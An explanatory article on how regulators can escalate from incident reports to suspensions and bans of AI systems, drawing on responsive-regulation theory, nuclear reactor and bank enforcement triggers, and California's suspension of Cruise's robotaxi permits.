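# How regulators can restrict, shut down or ban AI systems

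## How regulators step up from reports to bans

An AI regulator is any public body with legal power over the companies that build or run AI systems. Few countries have given the job to a single agency, so the regulator that acts may be a privacy authority, a transport department, a product-safety office or a ministry. When a system looks dangerous, the regulator may be able to ask for information, limit how the system runs, suspend it, take it off the market or ban it. An enforcement ladder is a set of such measures ordered from mild to severe, with some rule or practice for moving between them. Much of the theory of these ladders comes from studies of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies in the 1980s.

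### The steps

Corrin is a hypothetical AI system that answers calls to out-of-hours medical lines and advises each caller to rest, see a doctor or go to hospital. Its maker runs it over the internet for two hundred clinics, and another thirty have installed copies on their own computers.

Reporting is the mildest step. The maker sends the regulator information on a schedule or after something goes wrong. An incident report is a notice that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. For example, if Corrin tells a man having a stroke to sleep it off, the maker has three days to notify the regulator. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), a policy paper on the most capable AI models, proposes mandatory reports before release, after release and in real time when incidents happen.

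In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. Examiners might run five thousand recorded calls through Corrin and compare its advice with doctors' judgments. Ayobami proposes that developers hire government-accredited auditors. The regulator would step in for the riskiest systems or when the reports are inconsistent.

An operational restriction is the first measure that changes what Corrin's callers get. The system stays in use, but the regulator limits how, where or at what scale it may run, or who may run it. A nurse must now confirm Corrin's advice whenever a caller mentions chest pain or slurred speech, and Corrin may not take calls about small children.

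A suspension is a temporary stop that the regulator can lift when the maker meets stated conditions, such as Corrin missing fewer than one stroke in a thousand test calls. "Shutdown order" is a broader term for any binding instruction to stop running a system, whether temporarily or permanently.

Withdrawal stops further supply, so no new clinic can sign up. Recall goes further and takes back or disables what users already have. The difference hardly matters for the two hundred clinics that reach Corrin over the internet, since the maker can cut them all off in a minute. The thirty installed copies are harder to recall because somebody has to find them and get the owners to delete them.

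The last step is prohibition, a legal ban. It can apply to one named system or operator, such as Corrin or its maker, or to a whole kind of use, such as AI advising emergency callers with no human listening.

A regulator may also take some of these steps as provisional measures, which are restrictions that apply at once, before the full investigation or appeal is over. For example, if the regulator suspends Corrin on a Saturday because of two incident reports and opens its investigation on the Monday, the suspension is provisional.

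### Two meanings of "unacceptable"

Officials describe AI systems as posing an "unacceptable risk" in two different situations. In the first, lawmakers have banned a category of use in advance. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring by governments. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets these bans as a precaution against possible harm that legislators considered too grave to wait for.

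In the other situation, the use is lawful but a particular system is too risky. The same Act lets companies sell AI for sensitive tasks such as screening job applications, provided they reduce the risk that remains after all safeguards to an acceptable level. Teichmann concludes that nobody should deploy a system if even state-of-the-art safeguards cannot achieve this. Somebody has to make that judgment from evidence about the specific product.

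Regulators need a series of escalating steps only when they act on a finding about a particular system. When a use is banned, the regulator has to establish that the system falls within the banned category, and then no milder restriction is available, though the size of the fine can vary. Telling a city to run its social scoring more carefully, for example, would defeat the law. Evidence about a particular system accumulates gradually. Two incident reports about Corrin justify a milder response than a finished audit does, and a regulator that could only send a letter or impose a ban would have to do too little or too much in the first month.

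Ayobami proposes a law that sets out in advance what a developer must do at each risk level, with tests used to determine a model's level. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher would be at the third of four levels, and its developer would have to reduce the real-world risk to medium or keep the model off the market. If a model might reach the fourth level before its next tests and its developer lacked adequate safeguards, development would have to stop.

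### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the most influential account of how quickly regulators should escalate. It arranges enforcement measures in a pyramid, with the width of each layer representing the share of enforcement that happens there. At the base, inspectors persuade firms to comply. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to fix a problem and back down once the firm fixes it.

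Starting with persuasion is cheaper than starting with prosecution, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Treating people as crooks can also make them resist. Braithwaite's fieldwork found many managers who did expensive things because they thought them right, but who dug in when an inspector treated them that way. Friendly inspectors also learn more. On nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia, at least one member of staff almost always gave the team a useful tip. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators would have to rely heavily on persuasion anyway in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and AI fits that description well.

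The political scientist John Scholz had reached the same advice through game theory. In his model, the firm gains in any single round by cheating and the regulator gains by punishing, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When they meet repeatedly, a strategy called tit for tat does well. The regulator cooperates first, retaliates as soon as the firm cheats, and forgives as soon as the cheating stops.

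Retaliation has to be believable, though. Ayres and Braithwaite repeat an estimate from Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War. He thought 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. A drastic power is not a credible threat on its own. An agency that can only take a television station off the air will never do so over an ordinary offence, and the station's owners know it. Adding milder measures makes the threat credible because the regulator always has a next step it could plausibly take.

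With those layers in place, a very severe sanction at the top should make the milder ones at the bottom work better. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster with enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil rigs, that hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" but concede that the data could not show whether the agencies got better results.

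Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, adds that neither persuasion nor fines will work on a firm that is unable to comply. If the managers of a nuclear plant lack the engineering knowledge to run it, the regulator has to remove them or take away the company's licence. An AI developer that cannot work out why its model misbehaves is in much the same position. Stopping the model is then a way to protect people, whether or not the developer is acting in good faith.

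### When to skip steps, and what else can go wrong

Starting with the mildest measure was only ever a presumption. *Types of responsiveness*, by Braithwaite, notes that if a man has killed one hostage and threatens to kill another, the police may have to shoot him without a trial. Gunningham and Sinclair, two scholars of environmental regulation writing in the same 2017 volume, say gradual escalation is wrong when there is a serious risk of imminent harm that is catastrophic or irreversible. They say it is also wrong when a regulator has only one chance to influence the firm, since tit for tat requires repeated encounters. Ayres and Braithwaite had already acknowledged this problem with people who commit a single customs offence in a foreign country, though they doubted that any state had the resources to punish every minor case. The same problem would arise with AI if somebody posted a dangerous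 model online for anyone to download and then disappeared.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) lists more problems with the pyramid. Regulators find it hard to return to milder measures once punishment has damaged their relationship with a firm. Several agencies may regulate the same field and send a firm conflicting messages. The top sanction may be so severe, such as revoking a major utility's licence, that nobody believes the regulator will use it. The paper also cites an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that seems to me the most serious one for AI. Because the pyramid ties the regulator's response to how cooperative a firm is, a cooperative firm that causes widespread harm gets a light penalty, while an uncooperative one is punished heavily for a minor breach.

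Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent because it arises under the same conditions as cooperation. The Australian agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting when they dealt with a few companies in a single industry and when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, conditions that build trust but also make corruption easier. Advanced AI has few developers, and Ayobami points out that they are better placed than any regulator to judge what their own models can do. Ayres and Braithwaite would include public interest groups as full participants in the process and keep a right of appeal to independent courts. Critics quoted by Baldwin and Black expect gridlock and disputes over whom such groups represent.

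Regulators mostly don't follow the pyramid. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how the enforcement agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation, and found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, aimed at repairing harm, was associated with better attitudes but no clear change in behaviour. In related work on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that firms which saw the agency as both strong and fair improved in both attitudes and behaviour, but only a minority saw it that way. Inspectors are part of the reason, because their responses shift with how often they deal with a firm and with their own impression of its record, according to Regulatory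 Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020).

Braithwaite is more confident that the approach is effective, citing in *Responsive regulation* a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime and more than a hundred working papers on tax enforcement. On balance, the studies support having both gentle and severe powers. They give much less support to the idea that agencies will move between those powers as the theory prescribes. This is one reason some lawmakers write the steps down in advance, as in the graded oversight of nuclear reactors.

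### Deciding whether to stop a system

The pyramid is a guide to handling the operator. Whether the system should keep running in the meantime is a separate matter, and a cooperative maker does not make Corrin any safer tonight. A simple rule covers this part. Stop the system when

probability of harm × size of the harm × share of it that a stop would prevent > cost of stopping.

Divide the cost by the size and the share, and the result is the lowest probability at which a stop pays for itself.

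The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Corrin may have a fault that would cause €20 million of harm over the next month, while investigators look for it. After two incident reports, the investigators estimate a 10 per cent chance that the fault is real.

| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse confirms urgent calls | 40% | €0.4 million | 5% |
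| One-month suspension, backup nurses ready | 90% | €0.9 million | 5% |
| One-month suspension, no backup | 90% | €3 million | 17% |
| Permanent withdrawal | 90% | €15 million | 83% |

At 10 per cent, suspending Corrin without backup would prevent an expected €1.8 million of harm (0.10 × 20 × 0.9) but cost €3 million. The regulator should instead leave Corrin running and put nurses on the urgent calls, a restriction that prevents €0.8 million of harm for €0.4 million. If the clinics keep backup nurses on call, suspension costs €0.9 million and becomes the better choice, with a net benefit of €0.9 million against €0.4 million for the restriction, even though the evidence about Corrin has not changed. Permanent withdrawal needs near-certainty, because it protects callers no better than a suspension during the month in question and discards a system that may turn out to be sound. A regulator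 that wants to act early, on thin evidence, should therefore make suspensions cheap and easy to reverse.

Regulators can easily overlook the share of harm that a suspension prevents. If half the protection is lost because callers switch to an equally bad chatbot, the probability needed to justify a suspension without backup rises from 17 to 33 per cent.

The rule is hard to apply to harms that have no agreed price. Teichmann notes that the EU Act sets no numerical threshold for how much bias or loss of privacy is tolerable. The rule is also hard to apply to catastrophes, because the harm is so large that the answer depends on a tiny probability nobody can estimate well. Even then, people can use the rule to identify what they disagree about.

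### Six questions about any power to stop AI

Powers to restrict or stop AI systems vary a great deal from one law to the next. Six questions bring out most of the differences:

- Trigger: what finding or event allows the regulator to act, or obliges it to?
- Decider: does an agency act alone, or does it need a court, a minister or another government?
- Speed: how long does it take from the first warning to a binding order, and can a provisional measure come first?
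- Evidence: how sure must the decider be, and who has to prove what?
- Review: where can the operator contest the order, and does the system stay off while the challenge runs?
- Route back: what must the operator do to get the system running again, and who confirms that it has done it?

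## Fixed escalation steps for nuclear reactors and banks

Most regulators decide case by case how severely to act, but two American regimes set much of their response in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's 95 commercial power reactors, puts each reactor in one of five columns, and the column largely determines what the agency does next. Bank regulators use capital levels in a similar way, and they normally take over a bank within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Neither regime deals with AI, but both have run for more than 25 years, long enough to see where fixed steps work and where they fail.

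### How the NRC grades a fault

The NRC adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), the agency rates every reactor each quarter, using its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen indicators that the owner reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It colour-codes each finding and indicator green, white, yellow or red.

For most equipment faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the chance of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. Engineers calculate that chance from a model of the plant. They list the ways an accident could begin, estimate how often each pump, valve or operator will fail, and add up the frequencies of the combinations that end in core damage. The total per year of operation is the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process*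 (2026) gives the thresholds for each colour.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

A second set of thresholds, ten times stricter, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity early.

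The length of time a fault lasts matters as much as the fault itself:

increase = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × fraction of the year the fault lasted.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant's core damage frequency is normally 20 in a million a year, and would rise to 400 in a million if its backup cooling pump were out all year. If the pump is out for six hours, the added risk is about 0.3 in a million and the finding is green. A week adds 7 in a million, which is white. Three months adds 95 in a million, which is yellow, and six months makes the finding red. These ratings apply even if the reactor ran normally and never needed the pump.

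The method's main attraction is that the NRC can respond when the chance of an accident rises, before one happens, and can compare different kinds of faults. The NRC set its thresholds so that crossing one would mean much the same thing in any part of the plant, though it assesses findings about matters such as security using decision rules instead of an accident model.

The NRC is slow to assign colours, however. It aims to settle a serious finding within 255 days of identifying it, and then backdates the finding to the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the operator. An operator can appeal against a colour, but the finding counts during the appeal. The process also covers only dangers caused by the operator's poor performance. If a pump is unsafe but nobody at the plant did anything wrong, the NRC has to use other procedures.

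### The five columns

A chart called the Action Matrix shows how the NRC responds to different colours. The current version is in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual for the agency's staff.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Nothing worse than green, apart from white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
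| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white result | Inspects the operator's explanation and repairs |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | Inspects more widely; the regional head meets senior managers |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellows, or one red | Inspects the whole organisation and puts the operator's commitments in writing; may order a shutdown |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

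The NRC tightens oversight of a reactor faster than it relaxes it. Even after an indicator returns to green, the reactor stays in its column until the NRC completes the extra inspection for that column. A reactor in Column 4 must also stay there until its operator has carried out a list of agreed improvements and inspectors have checked them, even if no bad findings remain open. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC may monitor the reactor more closely than its new column requires.

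Staff can depart from the prescribed response in rare cases, but they can't change the column a reactor is placed in. The agency's executive director has to approve the departure, tell the commissioners and publish the reasons.

A reactor moves to Column 5 only if the NRC concludes that it can no longer trust the operator, for example because managers keep failing to stop serious problems from recurring. Red findings alone, however many, do not put a reactor there. Under the manual, a reactor would normally pass through Column 4 first, but this is not required. The process is therefore close to automatic until the plant might have to stop, when officials must make a judgment.

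Under the NRC's general rules, a shutdown order can take effect at once if public safety requires it, with a hearing afterwards. A panel then oversees the plant using a restart checklist, and the operator needs a letter of authorisation before it can run the reactor again. In some cases the commissioners themselves have to approve the restart.

### Palo Verde's decline and recovery

Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona, moved most of the way along the chart in the 2000s. In 2004 engineers discovered that the operator had left a section of emergency cooling pipe full of air instead of water. The air might have made the pumps fail in an accident, so the NRC issued a yellow finding. In 2006 an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 broke down, and the NRC issued a white finding. The yellow finding was still open, so the two together moved Unit 3 into Column 4.

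The plant's owner, Arizona Public Service, had at first attributed its poor results to isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that monitors reactor safety. The extra inspections then found several more such events. As the reactors fell into Columns 3 and 4, the company replaced the plant's senior managers. Unit 3 returned to routine oversight in 2009, and the NRC never had to order a shutdown.

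The chart worked roughly as intended in this case. A modest warning led to more inspection, which produced better evidence, which justified stronger pressure. It would work less well today because, under the criteria in force since May 2026, one yellow and one white finding put a reactor only in Column 3.

Reactors can also run for years in Column 4. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* lists three that were there in early 2017: both units of Arkansas Nuclear One and the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. All three were operating.

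### Davis-Besse and the empty fifth column

No reactor has ever been in Column 5. The closest test of the idea came early, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In August 2001 the NRC told reactor owners to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. Plants at high risk were to inspect by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

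In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a football-sized cavity. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's problems had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown, well above the 1 in 10,000 threshold for a red finding.

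Davis-Besse's colour ratings for that quarter were all green. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, these ratings led the NRC to regard the plant as the best performer in the Midwest. The accident model could have shown how dangerous a hole in the lid was, but only after somebody had found it. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

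The NRC did not use Column 5 even then. The plant was already off, so the agency sent a letter confirming that FirstEnergy would not restart it without permission. It also moved the plant to its separate process for troubled reactors that have shut down. The red finding became final in 2003, more than a year after the discovery. The NRC allowed a restart in March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million the following year.

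The empty column therefore has two explanations, and Davis-Besse supports both. Operators usually stop a failing plant themselves, partly because they know the NRC could make them, and the separate process handles the rest. The NRC may also be afraid to use its power, as in 2001, when it had an order ready but backed down after the operator objected. From the outside, that can look much the same as Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid working as intended, with a severe power that regulators rarely need to use.

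### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to make inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its oversight process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC staff responded in June with *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

Three white results in one area of performance used to count the same as one yellow and move a reactor to Column 3. NRC staff proposed that white results never add up in this way, and that white findings not count at all if the operator had identified the problem itself. The commissioners approved both changes in *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 26 January.

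The staff had decent arguments. No reactor had reached Column 3 by accumulating white results since 2015, so dropping the rule would have changed nothing in practice. Ignoring problems that operators find themselves gives operators a reason to look for them. The staff guessed that about a fifth of white findings would qualify.

Still, three white findings of 9 in a million each add up to 27 in a million, well into the yellow range. Simple addition is crude, since faults can overlap or make each other worse, but even ten white findings would now leave a reactor in Column 2. The credit for self-reporting also means that two reactors with the same fault can be in different columns because of who noticed it, so the column has become a less direct measure of danger.

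The NRC is also cutting inspections. Its *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 25 March reduced the main engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, among other reductions. Together with efficiencies from 2025 and proposals for security inspections, the changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justifies the cuts on the grounds that the industry has improved. In the first decade of the process, the worst performer, Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina, spent 67.5 per cent of its quarters outside Column 1, the top category. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in Column 1 and the other five in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

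Good ratings are weaker evidence when fewer people are checking, as Davis-Besse showed. To allow for this, the commissioners told staff to assess the combined effect of the changes later and to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. One NRC commissioner called the agency's decision to drop a planned review of all the performance indicators "a missed opportunity". Better indicators might have made up for some of the lost inspections. More changes may follow. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September 2026.

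### Prompt corrective action for banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover. Many gambled with insured deposits and lost more. Congress responded in 1991 with a procedure called prompt corrective action, now section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. Its stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term cost to the fund that insures deposits.

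The trigger is capital, which is roughly the value of a bank's assets in its accounts minus its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $94 of debts has $6 of capital to absorb losses. Congress created five categories and let regulators set the ratios that define them, except that the threshold for the lowest category must be at least 2 per cent. The table shows two of these ratios. The leverage ratio is core capital divided by average total assets. The total risk-based ratio uses a broader definition of capital and gives safer assets less weight.

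| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | Recovery plan; limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulator must intervene, for instance by forcing a share sale or merger; bonuses need approval |
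| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Not used | Receivership within 90 days, with narrow exceptions |

Two further risk-based ratios apply, and the worst result decides the category.

Larkfield, a hypothetical bank, starts with $1 billion of assets and then loses money on property loans. To keep the example simple, its leverage ratio always equals its tangible equity ratio and is always the capital measure on which it does worst.

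| Report filed | Capital | Assets | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | $60m | $1,000m | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| 30 July | $45m | $985m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| 30 October | $35m | $975m | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
| 30 January | $26m | $966m | 2.7% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 30 April | $18m | $958m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

By July Larkfield has lost a quarter of its capital, and the law still requires almost nothing. The restrictions begin in October. The bank generally has 45 days, until 14 December, to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any parent company must guarantee the plan up to a limit. The regulator then has about 60 days, until 12 February, to respond, but Larkfield has already fallen another capital category by then.

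From 30 January the regulator must take at least one serious measure. The law presumes that it will make the bank sell shares or merge, limit the interest the bank pays on deposits and tighten the rules on its dealings with affiliates. The regulator can also make the bank dismiss directors and senior executives. Anyone dismissed has ten days to ask for reinstatement, and must prove that keeping them would materially help the bank recover.

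The final deadline is 29 July, 90 days after the last report. By then the regulator must appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. With the consent of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the regulator may instead appoint a conservator, who runs the bank and tries to save it, or choose another course. If it chooses another course, it must document why that would work better, and the decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets a list of tests. For example, the bank must have positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail.

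Regulators can treat a bank more strictly than its capital alone would require if they find that it is in an unsafe condition. When a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, normally more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank and publish a report.

### How the bank triggers performed

The 2008 financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action, and the results were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the procedure because of falling capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about the same as at failed banks that had not gone through it. Regulators told the GAO that the procedure had still helped them close banks in an orderly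 way and had pushed other banks to raise capital.

A bank like Larkfield can close with capital left on paper and still cost the fund a lot. When it closes, its accounts show $958 million of assets and $940 million of debts, but bad loans had destroyed its capital long before the accounts reflected the losses. If the receiver can recover only 85 per cent of the assets' stated value, it gets $814 million, which is $126 million less than the debts.

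The GAO's main explanation was that trouble usually appears in a bank's loans, earnings or management before it reaches its capital. Regulators had often seen this trouble, as more than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But regulators did not consistently use their freedom to act early, and the GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices.

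Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without setting off any of the capital triggers. At the end of 2022 it was well capitalized, with a leverage ratio of about 8 per cent against the required 5. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and rising rates had cut the value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity by about $15 billion. Accounting rules let it keep them on its books at cost. If it had deducted the loss from its roughly $16 billion of equity, the remaining equity would have been less than 1 per cent of its assets, well below the line for receivership.

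On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. The following morning they asked for about $100 billion more, and California's banking regulator closed the bank. Deadlines of 45 days for a plan and 90 days for receivership were too slow for a two-day run. Supervisors already knew that the bank was badly run. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, but none of them automatically required a stronger response.

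### The case for and against automatic triggers

Automatic triggers counter regulators' reluctance to act. Closing a bank or a reactor does immediate, visible harm, while the disaster it prevents might never have happened, so officials find reasons to wait. They did this with the savings and loans in the 1980s and the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001. A trigger makes officials justify not acting. Under the bank law, an official who wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open has to explain why in writing, get a second agency to agree, and do both again every 90 days.

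Knowing the triggers in advance also helps companies predict how the regulator will respond to their next bad result, and a small firm can expect the same treatment as a well-connected one.

The main objection is that a trigger is only as reliable as the measure it uses. Companies also have a reason to improve the measure without reducing the danger, as when a bank delays admitting that a loan has gone bad. A fixed threshold can encourage regulators to treat anything that hasn't crossed it as safe. An automatic rule is also still subject to politics. The NRC's commissioners changed theirs in 2026 by approving a staff paper.

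In most of these cases, the measures that trigger escalation failed to show the problem in time. Davis-Besse was rated green and Silicon Valley Bank was rated well capitalized, so the prescribed steps never began. In the 2008 crisis they began too late. This is a reason to keep automatic triggers as a minimum, which requires regulators to respond at a certain point but leaves them free to act sooner. Congress wrote the bank law that way, although the GAO found that regulators made too little use of that freedom.

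### What an AI regulator would need

To copy either design, an AI regulator would need a measure of danger that it and developers agree on and that changes before harm occurs. Counts of incident reports are easy to collect, but they rise only after people have been hurt or nearly hurt. Tests of a model's capabilities can give an earlier warning, but they do not show how likely the model is to do harm in use, which also depends on its safeguards and users.

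Escalation steps are easiest to set when a system does one thing and its mistakes are easy to recognise. For Corrin, the hypothetical system that advises callers to medical lines, a regulator could measure how often it misses a stroke in test calls. If the rate rose above one miss in 1,000, the regulator might require a nurse to confirm urgent advice. If it rose above one in 100, the regulator might suspend the system.

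Rare failures are much harder to measure this way. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need about 3,000 simulated stroke calls without a miss to show that Corrin misses fewer than one stroke in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it misses fewer than one in 100,000. The simulated calls also have to resemble real ones.

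The NRC can work with much smaller probabilities than these without needing to observe meltdowns, because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a large AI model. A developer can also change a model overnight, so an old score may no longer apply to the system people are using.

A regulator could still fix the responses in advance, but for a general-purpose model, most of the steps would have to work like Column 5, where the consequence is known and officials judge whether it applies.

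## Driverless cars in California

California has applied a fuller set of graduated enforcement measures to driverless cars than regulators elsewhere have applied to any AI system. In October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which never got them back. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV could not have ordered a partial ban like that in 2023, because its rules then let it only ask a company to make changes voluntarily or take away its permit.

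### Permits and agencies

A company needs a separate DMV permit for each of three stages: testing with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over; testing with nobody at the wheel; and deployment, when it can offer the cars to the public. Current rules require 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use.

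Few companies advance beyond testing with a safety driver. Thirty-six held a permit for that in June 2026, and six had received one for driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Three had received a permit to deploy cars without a driver, and Cruise had since lost its permit.

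Each permit covers only certain conditions, such as particular areas, road types, speeds and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. A company with a deployment permit cannot add a new road type, or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, until the California DMV approves the change. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the 2026 rules for cars in public use, generally requires another 25,000 test miles first. Because the permit already lists the conditions one by one, the DMV can easily define a partial restriction, such as removing freeways from the list and leaving the other conditions unchanged.

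The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may run a passenger service with it. In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo's cars drive themselves in much more of the state, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In August 2026, CPUC staff were reviewing Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for the wider area, according to a letter from the CPUC (2026).

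The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls, which for a driverless car usually mean a software update. It does not license robotaxi companies. California's DMV may immediately suspend any car whose driving system is under an open federal recall. The boundary between federal and state authority isn't settled. The law firm Covington thinks some of California's design requirements, such as a voice link for emergency crews, may intrude on NHTSA's authority, in which case federal law might override them.

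### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's main source of information about driverless cars is the Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021. Under the order, a company must report a crash if its automated system was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Companies report less serious crashes monthly.

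Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the Assembly's briefing. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. These numbers are hard to interpret because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, and because the counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The Assembly cites research that found 58 per cent of driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Driverless cars may still have helped cause some of these by braking hard for no good reason.

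A crash-reporting order also depends on companies telling the whole story, and Cruise did not.

### The Cruise suspension

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. On 18 August the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV had no power to order this cut, but Cruise knew the DMV could suspend its permit.

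On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the missing footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened instead of describing it, and that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. None of the staff had told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

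On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

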